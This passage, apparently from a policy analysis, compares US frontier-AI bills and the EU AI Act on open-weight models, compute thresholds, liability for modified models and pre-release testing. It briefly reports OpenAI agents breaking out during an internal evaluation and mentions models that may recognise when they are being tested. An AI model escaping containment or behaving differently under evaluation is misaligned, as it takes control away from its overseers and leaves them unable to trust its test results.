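The definition also affects arguments about marginal risk. It excludes information already available from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model), so a developer apparently couldn't defend supplying dangerous information by pointing out that a rival's open model already does. But a separate clause on weapons covers only assistance that is "not publicly available", and it doesn't specify whether help from a rival's model counts as public. Regulators and courts would have to decide, and their answer would determine whether developers could use each release to help justify the next.

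The July bill would not apply to most people who publish models. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Only those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would need an assessment by a licensed outside body. EleutherAI is far below these limits. According to the Office of Rep. Obernolte, the sponsors wanted to spare smaller companies unnecessary red tape.

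But under the revenue test, a well-funded company that spent $5 billion on a model and gave it away would avoid the main duties if its revenue was below $50 million. The threshold for computing power has a similar problem, because the July text lets officials raise it but not lower it. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability, a dangerous model that takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations today would need only 0.8 × 10^26 and fall outside the law, so Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies here as well.

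*Congress moves at tech pace* records that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July, with four cosponsors from both parties. One cosponsor, Scott Peters, praised it for setting uniform standards instead of leaving companies with fifty sets of state rules. In September a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told the Senate not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Trahan's revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte does not formally back it, though Trahan says they are still talking. Of the three bills, only the SAFE draft has support from both parties, with one Republican backer.

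### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act already treats open-weight models separately. Companies that publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, together with its weights and information about its design and use, don't have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must give to regulators and business customers. They must still respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

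This exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must test them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. The law thus favors openness only in less powerful models, and Amodei's proposal makes much the same distinction.

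Europe has also had to decide who is responsible for a modified model, the question that caused so much trouble in California. Under European Commission guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible as its developer if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. SB 1047 took a similar approach, with a figure of 3 × 10^25 operations, or 30% of its own threshold. Both approaches share a weakness, because removing a model's safeguards takes far less than a third of the original computing power. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but if the weights have been published, this would stop official distribution without removing existing copies.

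### Whether testing has become common ground

Amodei believes testing before release is "close to a consensus", and some evidence supports him. All three American bills provide for evaluations, and the European law requires them for the most powerful models. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September wants mandatory, independent audits. Even the companies behind the open-weights letter praise "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation".

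People with different estimates of the risk can all support testing, because optimists expect most models to pass and pessimists expect some to fail. But this agreement lasts only until somebody has to choose the pass mark. Optimists may object when a test blocks a model that has harmed nobody, and pessimists who think a capable AI can recognise a test won't be reassured when a model passes.

The agreement is therefore mainly that AI models should be tested. The companies that signed the open-weights letter have not accepted that a regulator should be able to block a model's release because of a test result. The White House left open models out of its voluntary framework, although testing before release matters most for these models. The September coalition wants the government to set the standards, but the revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

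Tests before release would also have missed the July breach, because OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal evaluation. The SAFE draft would require tests before internal use, which is closer to what alignment researchers want, but neither Amodei's July statement nor the open-weights letter includes a comparable demand.

Any national rule also has to deal with weights published abroad. Amodei says effective testing would have to be global and include China, and thinks limited cooperation against AI-designed biological weapons may be possible because China would benefit too. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 before publishing it, which suggests that Chinese developers are willing to evaluate their models. But Z.ai set its own standard and then published a model that Anthropic considered dangerous.
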